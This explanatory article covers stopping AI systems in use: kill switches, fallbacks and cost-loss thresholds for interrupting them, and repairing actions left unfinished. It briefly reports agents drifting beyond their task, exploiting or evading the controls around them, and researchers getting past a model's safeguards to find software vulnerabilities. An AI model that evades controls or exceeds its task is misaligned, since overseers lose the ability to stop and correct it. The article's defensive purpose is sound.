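# Interrupting AI decision-making systems without causing outages: approval gates, instance swapping and graded degradation

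## What it means to interrupt a system that is in use

Companies and public bodies let AI systems make decisions that people wait for, such as whether a customer gets a refund, how fast a vehicle moves, or which change goes into a piece of software. Sometimes such a system goes wrong, or someone suspects that it has, and an operator has to step in while work is still arriving. An *interruption* is any outside intervention that stops, delays, replaces or restricts a system's decisions while it is in use. Examples include shutting the system down, making it wait for a supervisor's approval, and capping the amount it may pay out.

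Interrupting a system can do harm, sometimes more than the fault itself. *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, an article in the trade publication IT Brew, lists first the difficulty that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. An operator therefore has to work out how to stop the bad decisions without also stopping the good ones, and how sure to be before trying.

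### The basic terms

The nearest thing to an agreed vocabulary is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so it can be a second program. A controllable system must show its state well enough for the controller to steer it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A refund system that keeps no record of its decisions fails the first condition, and one that goes on paying after its control channel has gone down fails the second.

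ISO/IEC also define *transfer of control*, the change from one controller to another. One party releases the control points (the switches, functions or signal inputs used to steer the system) and another takes them over. This handover comes before any act of control by the new controller. A night supervisor who has just taken charge of the refund system has not yet stopped anything, but the minutes she spent taking over count toward the time needed to interrupt it.

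An *outage* is a period in which people or systems that depend on the decisions do not get them, or get them too late to use. For example, if a braking decision arrives after the vehicle has passed the junction, that is an outage even if no computer went down. Late decisions count because the usual meaning of *availability* includes timeliness. NIST, the US standards agency, defines availability in its glossary as ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information.

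A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. Switching a system off does not always put it in a safe state, though people tend to assume it does. Off is nearly a safe state for a refund system, but not for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, and for a chemical plant an abrupt shutdown can be the worst choice available. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping machines from escalators to AI agents, explains that the running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so a sudden halt can cause the release that the operators feared. European lawmakers took account of this in the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez observes that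 such provisions rarely define a safe state in enough detail.

Whether a system is safe is separate from whether it does its job. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted a repayment risk. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this failure has not put it in an unsafe state. Similarly, a refund system that someone has switched off is safe but in outage.

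Checks can fail too. Suppose every refund must pass a fraud check before payment, and the check stops answering. A *fail-open* design lets the refund through, so the service keeps running without protection, while a *fail-closed* design blocks it, so the broken check causes an outage. Plant engineers commonly build automatic shutdowns so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state, which they can do because they have worked out beforehand what that state is.

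Two kinds of error remain. A *false trip* is an interruption when nothing was wrong. Ye (2020), writing for process-safety engineers in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, defines it as the activation of a safety function when there is no demand for it. A *missed fault* is a real fault that no interruption stopped. Perez's escalator cases illustrate both. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man at its foot, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making the button harder to notice reduces false trips but increases missed faults.

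### Four stages, each of which takes time

To interrupt a system in use, somebody has to detect the problem, decide to intervene, act, and then return the system to service. Each stage can go wrong, and each takes time even when the interruption goes well.

A *monitor*, a program that watches the system and raises an alarm or scores each action for risk, may detect a fault. A customer may also notice one and complain. Some faults become apparent only late. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would justify stopping it.

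Deciding to interrupt a system takes authority, and the person on the spot may have none. In another of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account on the system. Authority may also be unclear inside companies, where either the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer might be the one entitled to interrupt the system, a question raised in IT Brew. People with full authority also hesitate. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, which found that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require.

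Most actions take time, so when a system is interrupted, some will be *in flight*, begun but not finished, such as a bank transfer halfway through processing. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI agents, has the shutdown controller identify related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If task records are incomplete, it is harder to stop only the affected work, and the shutdown may also disrupt unrelated tasks.

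After an interruption, the system has to be returned to service. *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the system will reuse before it restarts. This stage is as necessary after a mistaken interruption as after a justified one, which is why *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the safety of large groups of interacting AI agents, pairs the power to interrupt with procedures for resuming safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

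Harm builds up through all four stages. The fault keeps doing damage until the intervention takes effect, and after that the harm comes from people having to wait until the system returns to service.

### A refund system with invented figures

The following case and all its numbers are fictional. The numbers are round to make it easier to compare very different interruptions.

A retailer's AI system decides 600 refund claims an hour. When faulty, it wrongly approves 10% of them at $50 each, which loses the retailer $3,000 an hour. Each delayed claim costs $2, so switching the system off and delaying all 600 claims costs $1,200 an hour.

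The fault costs $50 a minute and the stop costs $20 a minute. Suppose the fault begins at 9:00. The monitor raises an alarm at 9:20, the supervisor decides at 9:30, the stop takes effect at 9:32, and a checked system is back in service at 11:02. Thirty-two minutes of bad refunds cost $1,600, and ninety minutes of waiting cost $1,800. An instant switch would have saved the retailer $100, while halving the time taken by the checks before the restart would have saved $900. The switch, which is the part people argue about, accounts for very little of the total cost in this example.

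A gentler option is to use a *fallback*, which makes decisions in place of the main system. It can be another model, fixed rules or people. The retailer has fixed rules that can decide 70% of claims with no extra errors, and it holds the other 30% until the main system returns. Holding 180 claims an hour at $2 each costs $360 an hour.

### How sure the operator has to be

At 9:20 the supervisor has an alarm and does not know whether the fault is real. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision since at least the 1960s, using the cost-loss model. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the model's four outcomes. A user who takes precautions pays a cost C whether a storm comes (a hit) or not (a false alarm). A user who takes none pays a larger loss L if the storm comes (a miss) and nothing if it does not (a correct rejection).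 For the refund system, the false alarm is a false trip and the miss is a missed fault.

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Carrying on costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × L. Interrupting costs C either way. Interrupting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Interrupting a system is worthwhile when the probability that the fault is real exceeds the cost of interrupting divided by the loss that the interruption prevents. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, the forecasters Palmer and Richardson give a simple example. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it is worth taking whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1.

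For the full stop, the ratio is 1,200 / 3,000, so the supervisor needs to be more than 40% sure that the fault is real. For the fallback, the ratio is 360 / 3,000, so the supervisor needs to be more than 12% sure. The table shows the cost of one hour under each choice and the expected cost when the supervisor puts the probability of a real fault at 20%.

| Choice | Fault is real | Nothing is wrong | Expected cost at 20% |
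|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $3,000 | $0 | $600 |
| Full stop | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Fallback to fixed rules | $360 | $360 | $360 |

When the probability of a real fault is 20%, a full stop does twice as much expected harm as the suspected fault, but the fallback is still worth using. An operator can use a less costly interruption on weaker evidence, which matters most early on, when an alarm by itself may leave the probability of a real fault well below the 40% that would justify a full stop. A supervisor who can only shut the system down has to keep investigating while the fault, if there is one, costs $50 a minute, whereas one with a fallback can switch to it before investigating.

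### What the rule assumes

The thresholds depend on three assumptions, and real systems will break all of them to some degree.

One assumption is that the interruption and the fault last equally long, since the division compares an hour of each. Suppose instead that a scheduled update would fix the fault within an hour, but restarting after a full stop takes three. The stop then costs $3,600 and prevents at most $3,000 in losses, so it isn't justified even if the fault is certain. Three hours of fallback would cost $1,080, and the probability of a fault needed to justify it would rise from 12% to 36%.

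The arithmetic also assumes that the interruption prevents all of the loss. If so, the fallback beats the full stop at every probability, since it prevents the same loss for less money. But fixed rules may let through some of the same bad claims. If they prevent only half of the loss, the fallback is worth using only above a probability of 360 / 1,500, or 24%. Once the supervisor is more than 56% sure, the full stop is better, because the $1,500 an hour that the fallback fails to prevent, weighted by that probability, exceeds the $840 that it saves in waiting. So when a fallback prevents only part of the loss, it makes sense to carry on while the evidence is weak, fall back when it is moderate, and stop when it is strong.

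The third assumption, that money can measure the harm, is the most likely to mislead. The rule minimises the average cost over many alarms, but an operator who could not survive one very large loss wants to limit the worst losses instead. Stephenson shows how much these two aims can differ. In his example, a hazard strikes about one time in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest with a warning system that raises false alarms on 8% of the occasions when no hazard occurs. To keep the rare, very large losses as small as possible, the user should accept false alarms on 23% of those occasions. An operator who fears a ruinous loss therefore has reason to interrupt more readily than C / L would suggest.

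Some harm cannot sensibly be given a price. ISO/IEC also warn that an operator cannot always reverse the side effects of a change in a system's state, and injury is the obvious example. Where injury is possible, the decision to interrupt the system should not depend on a supervisor's calculation of costs. In process plants, technical standards and operating licences set the shutdown thresholds in advance.

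### Other ways to interrupt

Besides the full stop and the fallback, other methods can reduce the disruption that interrupting a system causes. An *approval gate* holds an action until a person allows or refuses it, so it delays only the actions that go through it. An *instance swap* moves live work from one running copy of the system to another without stopping the service, which helps when the problem is in one copy's memory or context and not in the model that both copies share. *Graded degradation* reduces speed, scope or permissions in planned steps. For example, the refund system might first lose the power to approve claims above $40 and only later the power to approve any claims.

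*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build in a range of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. It recommends that deployers set the thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Deployers can make a first estimate of each threshold from the ratio of cost to loss, provided that someone has measured the cost of each step.

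## Switching the whole system off

The simplest way to interrupt an AI system is to switch it off. The 40% threshold for a full stop of the refund system relies on a switch that immediately stops the whole system and nothing else. Real switches often don't do all of this, and the term "kill switch" is used for very different things.

### How much a switch stops

Off switches differ in scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session (one continuous exchange with the system), an agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks) or a whole company account. A developer can also withdraw a model from all its customers or close its entire service. In Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says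 that stopping the AI in one building or data centre could be trivially easy, because someone could cut the power. A worldwide stop might mean shutting down the internet.

A narrower stop costs less. Suppose that all of the refund system's bad approvals come from claims made through the retailer's phone app, which account for 100 of the 600 claims an hour. Halting only those claims costs $200 an hour and still prevents the full $3,000 loss, so the supervisor needs to be only about 7% sure that the fault is real. If there is an even chance that a real fault lies somewhere else, halting the app claims prevents $1,500 on average, and the threshold doubles to about 13%. That is still far below the 40% threshold for halting all claims, so a narrow stop can be a sensible first move even when the operator is unsure where the fault is.

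### What a switch cuts

The parts of an agent usually run in different places. The model, often on its developer's servers, decides what to do. A smaller program called the *harness* gives the model its instructions, stores its memory and carries out its decisions. The harness needs a network and credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to reach other systems. All of this software needs chips to run on. An operator can cut off any one of these parts and leave the rest working.

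Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star that the model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage and script, so an understudy can take the part if the actor drops out. A harness that loses its connection to OpenAI's model can continue the same task with one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. Nguyen estimates that a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code. It can sit on several computers at once, which makes it hard to find every copy.

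For the refund system, the options look like this:

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The process (the running harness) | New decisions from that copy | Other copies, scheduled restarts, payments already with the bank |
| The credentials | New logins to the payment system | The process, and any session that the bank does not close |
| The network | Contact with the bank and with a remote model | The process, which a remote stop command can no longer reach |
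| The computing power | Everything on those machines, including unrelated work | Copies on other machines |

Interim advice on AI agents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published on 20 August 2026, says organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the agency's warning that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Operators may also need to restrict network access quickly and break the connection between the agent and the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage, and recommends credentials that expire quickly. Such credentials make an incomplete stop less dangerous, because a copy the operator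 has missed soon loses its access unless something renews them.

The order of the shutdown steps matters too. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that an operator needs remote access to stop a system on somebody's local device. If the operator cuts the network first, the stop command can't get through, and the program keeps running with whatever it can reach on that device.

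In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building an off switch into AI chips by making them run only with a valid operating licence. Withdrawing the licence would take away the computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but according to Axios, the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

### The argument that an off switch makes a system safe

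It is tempting to conclude that a system is safe as long as someone can always switch it off. The conclusion needs at least four premises:

1. Someone notices the fault before it has done serious harm.
2. The switch reaches every running copy.
3. The system causes no harm once it has stopped.
4. Nobody depends on the system for anything essential.

All four may hold for a photo-editing tool on one laptop. For larger systems, at least one of them tends to fail.

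### Noticing in time

In 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders in US shares, installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began running obsolete code, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had already been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm. Before the opening, a Knight system had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The order-routing system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

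Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the orders. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then started running the old code as well.

Knight's fault cost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, compared with $50 a minute for the retailer's refund system. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives its engineers 30 minutes to verify an alert. In that time, a fault would cost about $300 million at Knight's rate and $1,500 at the retailer's. Whether people can notice a fault in time depends on how fast it does damage. For a system like Knight's, a switch that waits for a person is too slow unless someone with the authority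 to use it is already watching.

### Reaching every copy

If a model runs only on servers that its developer controls or can have shut off, the developer can in principle stop every copy. Anthropic did roughly this in June 2026, and the episode showed that such a switch can stop far more than intended.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export-control directive three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down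 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including US citizens, whom the directive did not cover. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could cleanly stop a whole model but not block a single class of user from it, so the interruption affected more people than the directive required, for a reason unrelated to the suspected fault.

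The stop was also not instant. Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived, even though the directive had immediate effect. One user's log does not show when everyone else lost access, or how much of the delay was spent deciding what to do.

Even a complete shutdown of Fable 5 may have removed very little danger. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if it is right, the case for the shutdown was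 very weak, because only the loss that an interruption prevents counts under the cost-loss rule. If attackers can get the same help from a dozen other models, that loss is close to zero, and even certainty that the safeguards had failed would not justify the shutdown. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that, before restricting a US model of this kind, the government should have to show that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

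No switch can shut down open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Developers cannot recall the files once people have downloaded them, so the Center for Data Innovation argues for intervening before publication. Systems on privately owned devices are also hard to shut down, because owners can tamper with the devices to block the command. Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction. She expects emergency shutdowns to help with some problems but not others.

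### Stopping in a safe state

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more vehicles. Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police recorded no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other cars rear-ending stationary ones.

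Police blamed a suspected system failure and did not describe the halt as a deliberate shutdown. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) links the halt to a self-check meant to bring a car into a "minimal risk" condition. If that is correct, the cars worked as intended, but their designers had chosen a poor safe state. The trade site offers this only as the likely explanation, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

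Stopping in a traffic lane becomes more hazardous as more cars do it, whatever the cause. Other drivers can usually get around one stalled taxi until a recovery crew tows it away, but a hundred stalled taxis can block the roads that the crews need. A stop that is acceptable when tested on one vehicle may therefore be dangerous when applied to the whole fleet at once. An operator who deliberately stopped every car with a single switch could cause the same blockage. A safer design would have the cars refuse new passengers and pull off the road before stopping, but this takes longer and requires the driving software to keep working until then.

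### What depended on Fable 5

The Fable 5 shutdown was a mild test of dependence because customers had had the model for only three days, too little time for most businesses to build anything essential on it, and Anthropic's older models were still running. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them, Opus 4.8, but his request was not forwarded to that model. A person reading the message could switch in a minute, but software that called Fable 5 by name would have failed unless its developers had programmed an alternative.

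Accounts of concrete losses are scarce. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Shutdown Exposed a New Concentration Risk* mentions users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and cites reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. If those reports are right, a shutdown ordered on security grounds interrupted a government's safety testing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies that had built the models into their products might face interruptions. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that phrase describes how widely the model was available and gives little indication of who was harmed.

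The outage lasted much longer than the service had been running. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users of Anthropic's own products, and soon afterwards to customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. It came back with a new safety filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. This time, requests that the filter blocks go to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Within days some users were complaining that the model performed worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

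A shutdown of a model that businesses had used for a year would be a harder test. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio expects it could disrupt workflows overnight, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models. They made these predictions in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, and no shutdown on that scale has yet tested them.

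Keeping a second model ready protects against outages but makes the system harder to stop. Software that switches to another provider when the first one fails would have kept a refund service running on 12 June, but it also keeps a misbehaving agent running when an operator cuts off its model. An operator who wants both continuity and control has to put the off switch in the harness, where it can block every model at once, and keep a separate setting for replacing an unavailable model. If one mechanism does both, an emergency stop will trigger the automatic replacement, just as a provider failure would.

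### When the switch causes the outage

The argument for off switches also assumes that using one does no damage of its own. On 5 December 2025, using one did cause damage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites.

Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed flaw in a widely used web framework, and an internal testing tool could not handle the change. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch built for disabling filter rules that misbehave. Most such rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging a request, but the testing tool relied on a rule that runs a second set of rules and collects the results. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of that kind (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch skipped the rule correctly, but because of a bug that had been in the code for years,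 a later step still tried to fetch the missing results and failed, and the servers sent visitors error messages instead of web pages.

The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The change took a minute to spread across the network. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later, at 8:50, but engineers did not reverse the change until 9:11, and the reversal took another minute to spread. As in the refund example, people spent most of the time working out what had happened and what to do, and very little of it operating the switch.

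The outage was so large partly because the kill switch reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare had sent out the protective change gradually, but the kill switch used a separate system that lacked gradual rollouts. The company had begun adding them after a similar outage on 18 November but had not finished. Two weeks after the December failure, Cloudflare (2025) described this work as part of a plan named "Code Orange: Fail Small".

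A gradual switch is also slower, and the cost of the delay depends on the fault. If the retailer tries its off switch on a tenth of the refund system for two minutes before stopping the rest, the bad refunds that continue in the meantime cost $90, a low price for finding out whether the switch works. At Knight Capital, the same precaution would have cost about $18 million. Operators of fast systems therefore have to test the switch before an emergency, on every kind of component it may have to stop.

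*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, still defends kill switches. It argues that any feature that makes a system more reliable also makes it more complex, and that complexity brings unforeseen failures. The author thinks engineers can only trade one risk for another.

### What authorities ask for

European law comes closest to covering both the stop and what follows it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be halted in a safe state. Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because redundancy is optional, the provider of a refund system with a reliable off switch and no fallback could comply with Article 14 and argue that it met Article 15 by other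 means.

British politicians have concentrated on who may order a shutdown. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers". Under the text published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, ministers could order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net".

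The two powers in Sobel's text would have very different side effects. A data centre often holds the work of many organisations, so closing one to stop a single AI system could take down the essential services that the amendment is supposed to protect. The closure might also fail to stop the AI. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI systems run across many data centres, which have backups designed to preserve work in an outage. The power to shut down a specific AI system is better wherever someone can identify and reach that system, and it would be better if ministers had to try it first.

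In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The June directive raised the question of when the government should use such a power. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent legal standard for using it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

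A legal standard would also correct an incentive problem. The cost-loss rule works when the person deciding weighs both the cost of interrupting and the loss from carrying on. In June the Commerce Department made the decision, while Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all the cost of the outage. Officials in that position have a strong reason to avoid missed faults but little reason to avoid false trips. They are likely to shut systems down too readily unless the law makes them consider the harm to people who depend on those systems.

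### The case for keeping a full stop

Despite these failures, an operator should keep a full stop available, because every gentler interruption depends on knowing something about the fault. A narrow stop works only if the operator knows where the fault is, and a fallback works only if the fault has not affected it too. Sometimes people know only that the system is doing damage. Surfing Complexity similarly argues that systems will eventually behave in ways nobody expected, and that the more controls an operator has when this happens, the better. Cloudflare had used its kill switch successfully in several earlier incidents.

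An operator can also stop the whole system from outside it. Turner reports an NCSC warning that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so an operator may not be able to rely on a limit that the agent's own software enforces. Axios describes a product whose seller claims that its stop command works even if an agent tries to evade it. Cutting power to the machines doesn't depend on such a claim, but any copies elsewhere would remain.

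Sometimes an outage does less harm than leaving the system running. A morning without trading would have cost Knight Capital some revenue and annoyed its customers. Even a small probability of a serious fault would have justified stopping, because the possible loss was $460 million.

An operator has to practise using the switch to be able to use it under pressure. Stopping the refund system for ten minutes on a quiet morning delays at most 100 claims and costs at most $200, which is what the fault costs in four minutes. The drill would show the retailer which other systems break when refunds stop, whether the switch reaches every copy of the refund system, and how many payments it leaves half finished.

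## Unfinished actions, undo and return to service

A stop usually arrives while refunds are in progress. If the refund system handles 600 claims an hour and each takes 30 seconds, it has five claims in progress on average, and a stop leaves each of them at whatever step it had reached. New claims keep arriving at ten a minute. Before the system can return to service, somebody has to settle the unfinished claims and decide how to work through the queue.

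### One refund, stopped in four places

The system handles an approved refund in five steps. It decides the claim, reserves $50 in the retailer's account, sends the payment through the bank, records the refund in the retailer's books and notifies the customer. If the system is stopped partway through, the repair depends on which step it had reached.

| Last step finished | What the stop leaves behind | Repair |
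|---|---|---|
| Decide | A decision in the system's memory; no money has moved | Decide the claim again if the decision is lost |
| Reserve money | $50 that neither the retailer nor the customer can use | Release the money or go on to pay |
| Send payment | A customer who has the money, and books that show an open claim | Find the payment at the bank and record it |
| Record | Correct books, and a customer who has heard nothing | Send the notice late |

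The most dangerous time to stop the system is after it has paid a claim but before it has recorded the payment. If someone then restarts the system from the books, the claim will still appear open and the system will pay it again.

Interrupting a bigger job leaves more to repair. If the retailer stops halfway through moving 100,000 customer records to a new database, each database holds the current version of half the records, and neither can serve every customer.

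### When nobody knows whether the payment went out

An agent can also be stopped mid-step, for example after it has sent a payment instruction but before the bank has replied. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a missing reply can mean that the action failed, took effect or is still in progress. Stopping the agent doesn't settle the outcome, because another system may still be processing the instruction, as an opinion article in Gulf News notes.

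In *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for AI agents, the software logs every action with a unique number and marks it as incomplete or complete. If the refund system logs each payment as incomplete before it contacts the bank, the log shows the operator which payments are in doubt after a stop, but not which of those the bank has paid.

Asking the bank may not settle it either. Suppose the bank can take ten minutes to process an instruction. The operator asks after three minutes, finds no payment and sends the instruction again. Five minutes later the first instruction goes through, and the customer ends up with $100. Under Zhu and colleagues' rules, a missing payment therefore doesn't prove failure while an earlier request could still take effect. If the bank guarantees a ten-minute limit, the operator can wait ten minutes and then ask. Without that guarantee, some payments may stay unresolved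 until someone at the bank investigates.

### Stopping at a safe point

An operator can reduce the repair work by choosing where the system stops. One option is to *drain* the refund system, letting it finish the claims it has begun but accept no new ones. With five claims in progress and one in ten wrongly approved, draining costs about $25 in expected bad refunds, which is probably less than paying someone to trace the five claims. Draining doesn't suit a migration with six hours left to run, or a system that may be emptying an account.

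The system can also halt just before any action that changes something outside it. Strands Agents' *Interrupts*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a pause immediately before a tool call (an agent's request to run a program or contact another service). The toolkit can save the agent's state, so a person can answer later and the agent can continue from the same point. Other tool calls made at the same time still run unless they are interrupted too, so pausing one payment doesn't stop the others.

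Long jobs need *checkpoints*, saved states from which work can resume. A migration that saves its position after every 1,000 records repeats at most 1,000 after a stop. A checkpoint also lets another instance take over the work.

But restoring a checkpoint brings back only what it contains. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing agents' actions, notes that a checkpoint can restore an agent's memory but can't take back an email or a booking. If the refund system saved its state just before sending a payment, restoring that state makes it send the payment again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists such duplicates as a known failure, along with the revival of permissions that the agent has already used. A supervisor's approval for one payment could then authorise a second one.

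### Making a repeated request harmless

An *idempotency key* is a unique label that lets the receiver of a request recognise a repeat. For a refund it works like this:

1. The system derives a key from the claim number and saves it before contacting the bank.
2. It sends the payment instruction with the key attached.
3. The bank stores the key together with the payment.
4. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the first result and pays nothing more.

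After a stop, the restarted system can resend every incomplete payment with its original key, so the operator does not have to find out first which payments went through.

This works only if the bank supports such keys and still has them on record. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a payment resent after a longer outage counts as new. Deriving the key from the claim number also matters because an AI system might decide the same claim again after a restart and would otherwise attach a new key.

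### Reversing an action or making up for it

Idempotency keys prevent a second payment, but they don't help when the first payment was a mistake. Whether the retailer can correct a mistaken action depends on the kind of action.

Some actions are reversible, so the operator can restore the earlier state, for example by releasing reserved money. Others can only be compensated for by a second action that makes up for the first without erasing it, such as cancelling a hotel booking for a fee or adding a correcting entry to the books. A few can be neither reversed nor compensated for, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, separates local changes, which the software can roll back, from externally visible effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for.

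Payments are hard to reverse because getting the money back usually depends on someone else. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik warns that bank transfers are harder to undo than changes inside a company's own systems.

Compensation usually follows the *saga pattern*, which *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky agent actions, traces to 1987 work by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Developers split a long job into short steps and write a compensating action for each. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order. To undo a mistaken refund that it has already recorded, the software would correct the books, ask the bank to recall the payment, and then return the money to the retailer's free balance.

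Compensation can fail too. The bank may not answer the recall request, which leaves a second action with an unknown outcome. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that were active at the same time. For example, if a second agent has already used the customer's refund as credit for a new order, recalling the money leaves that order unpaid.

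Someone also has to work out the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this to a language model, which may invent an operation that doesn't work. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends in IT Brew that agents leave critical tasks to fixed scripts. Such a script can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse operation. This is better because the script can copy the original state before the action, and that state may be gone afterwards.

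### Holding an action for a cancellation window

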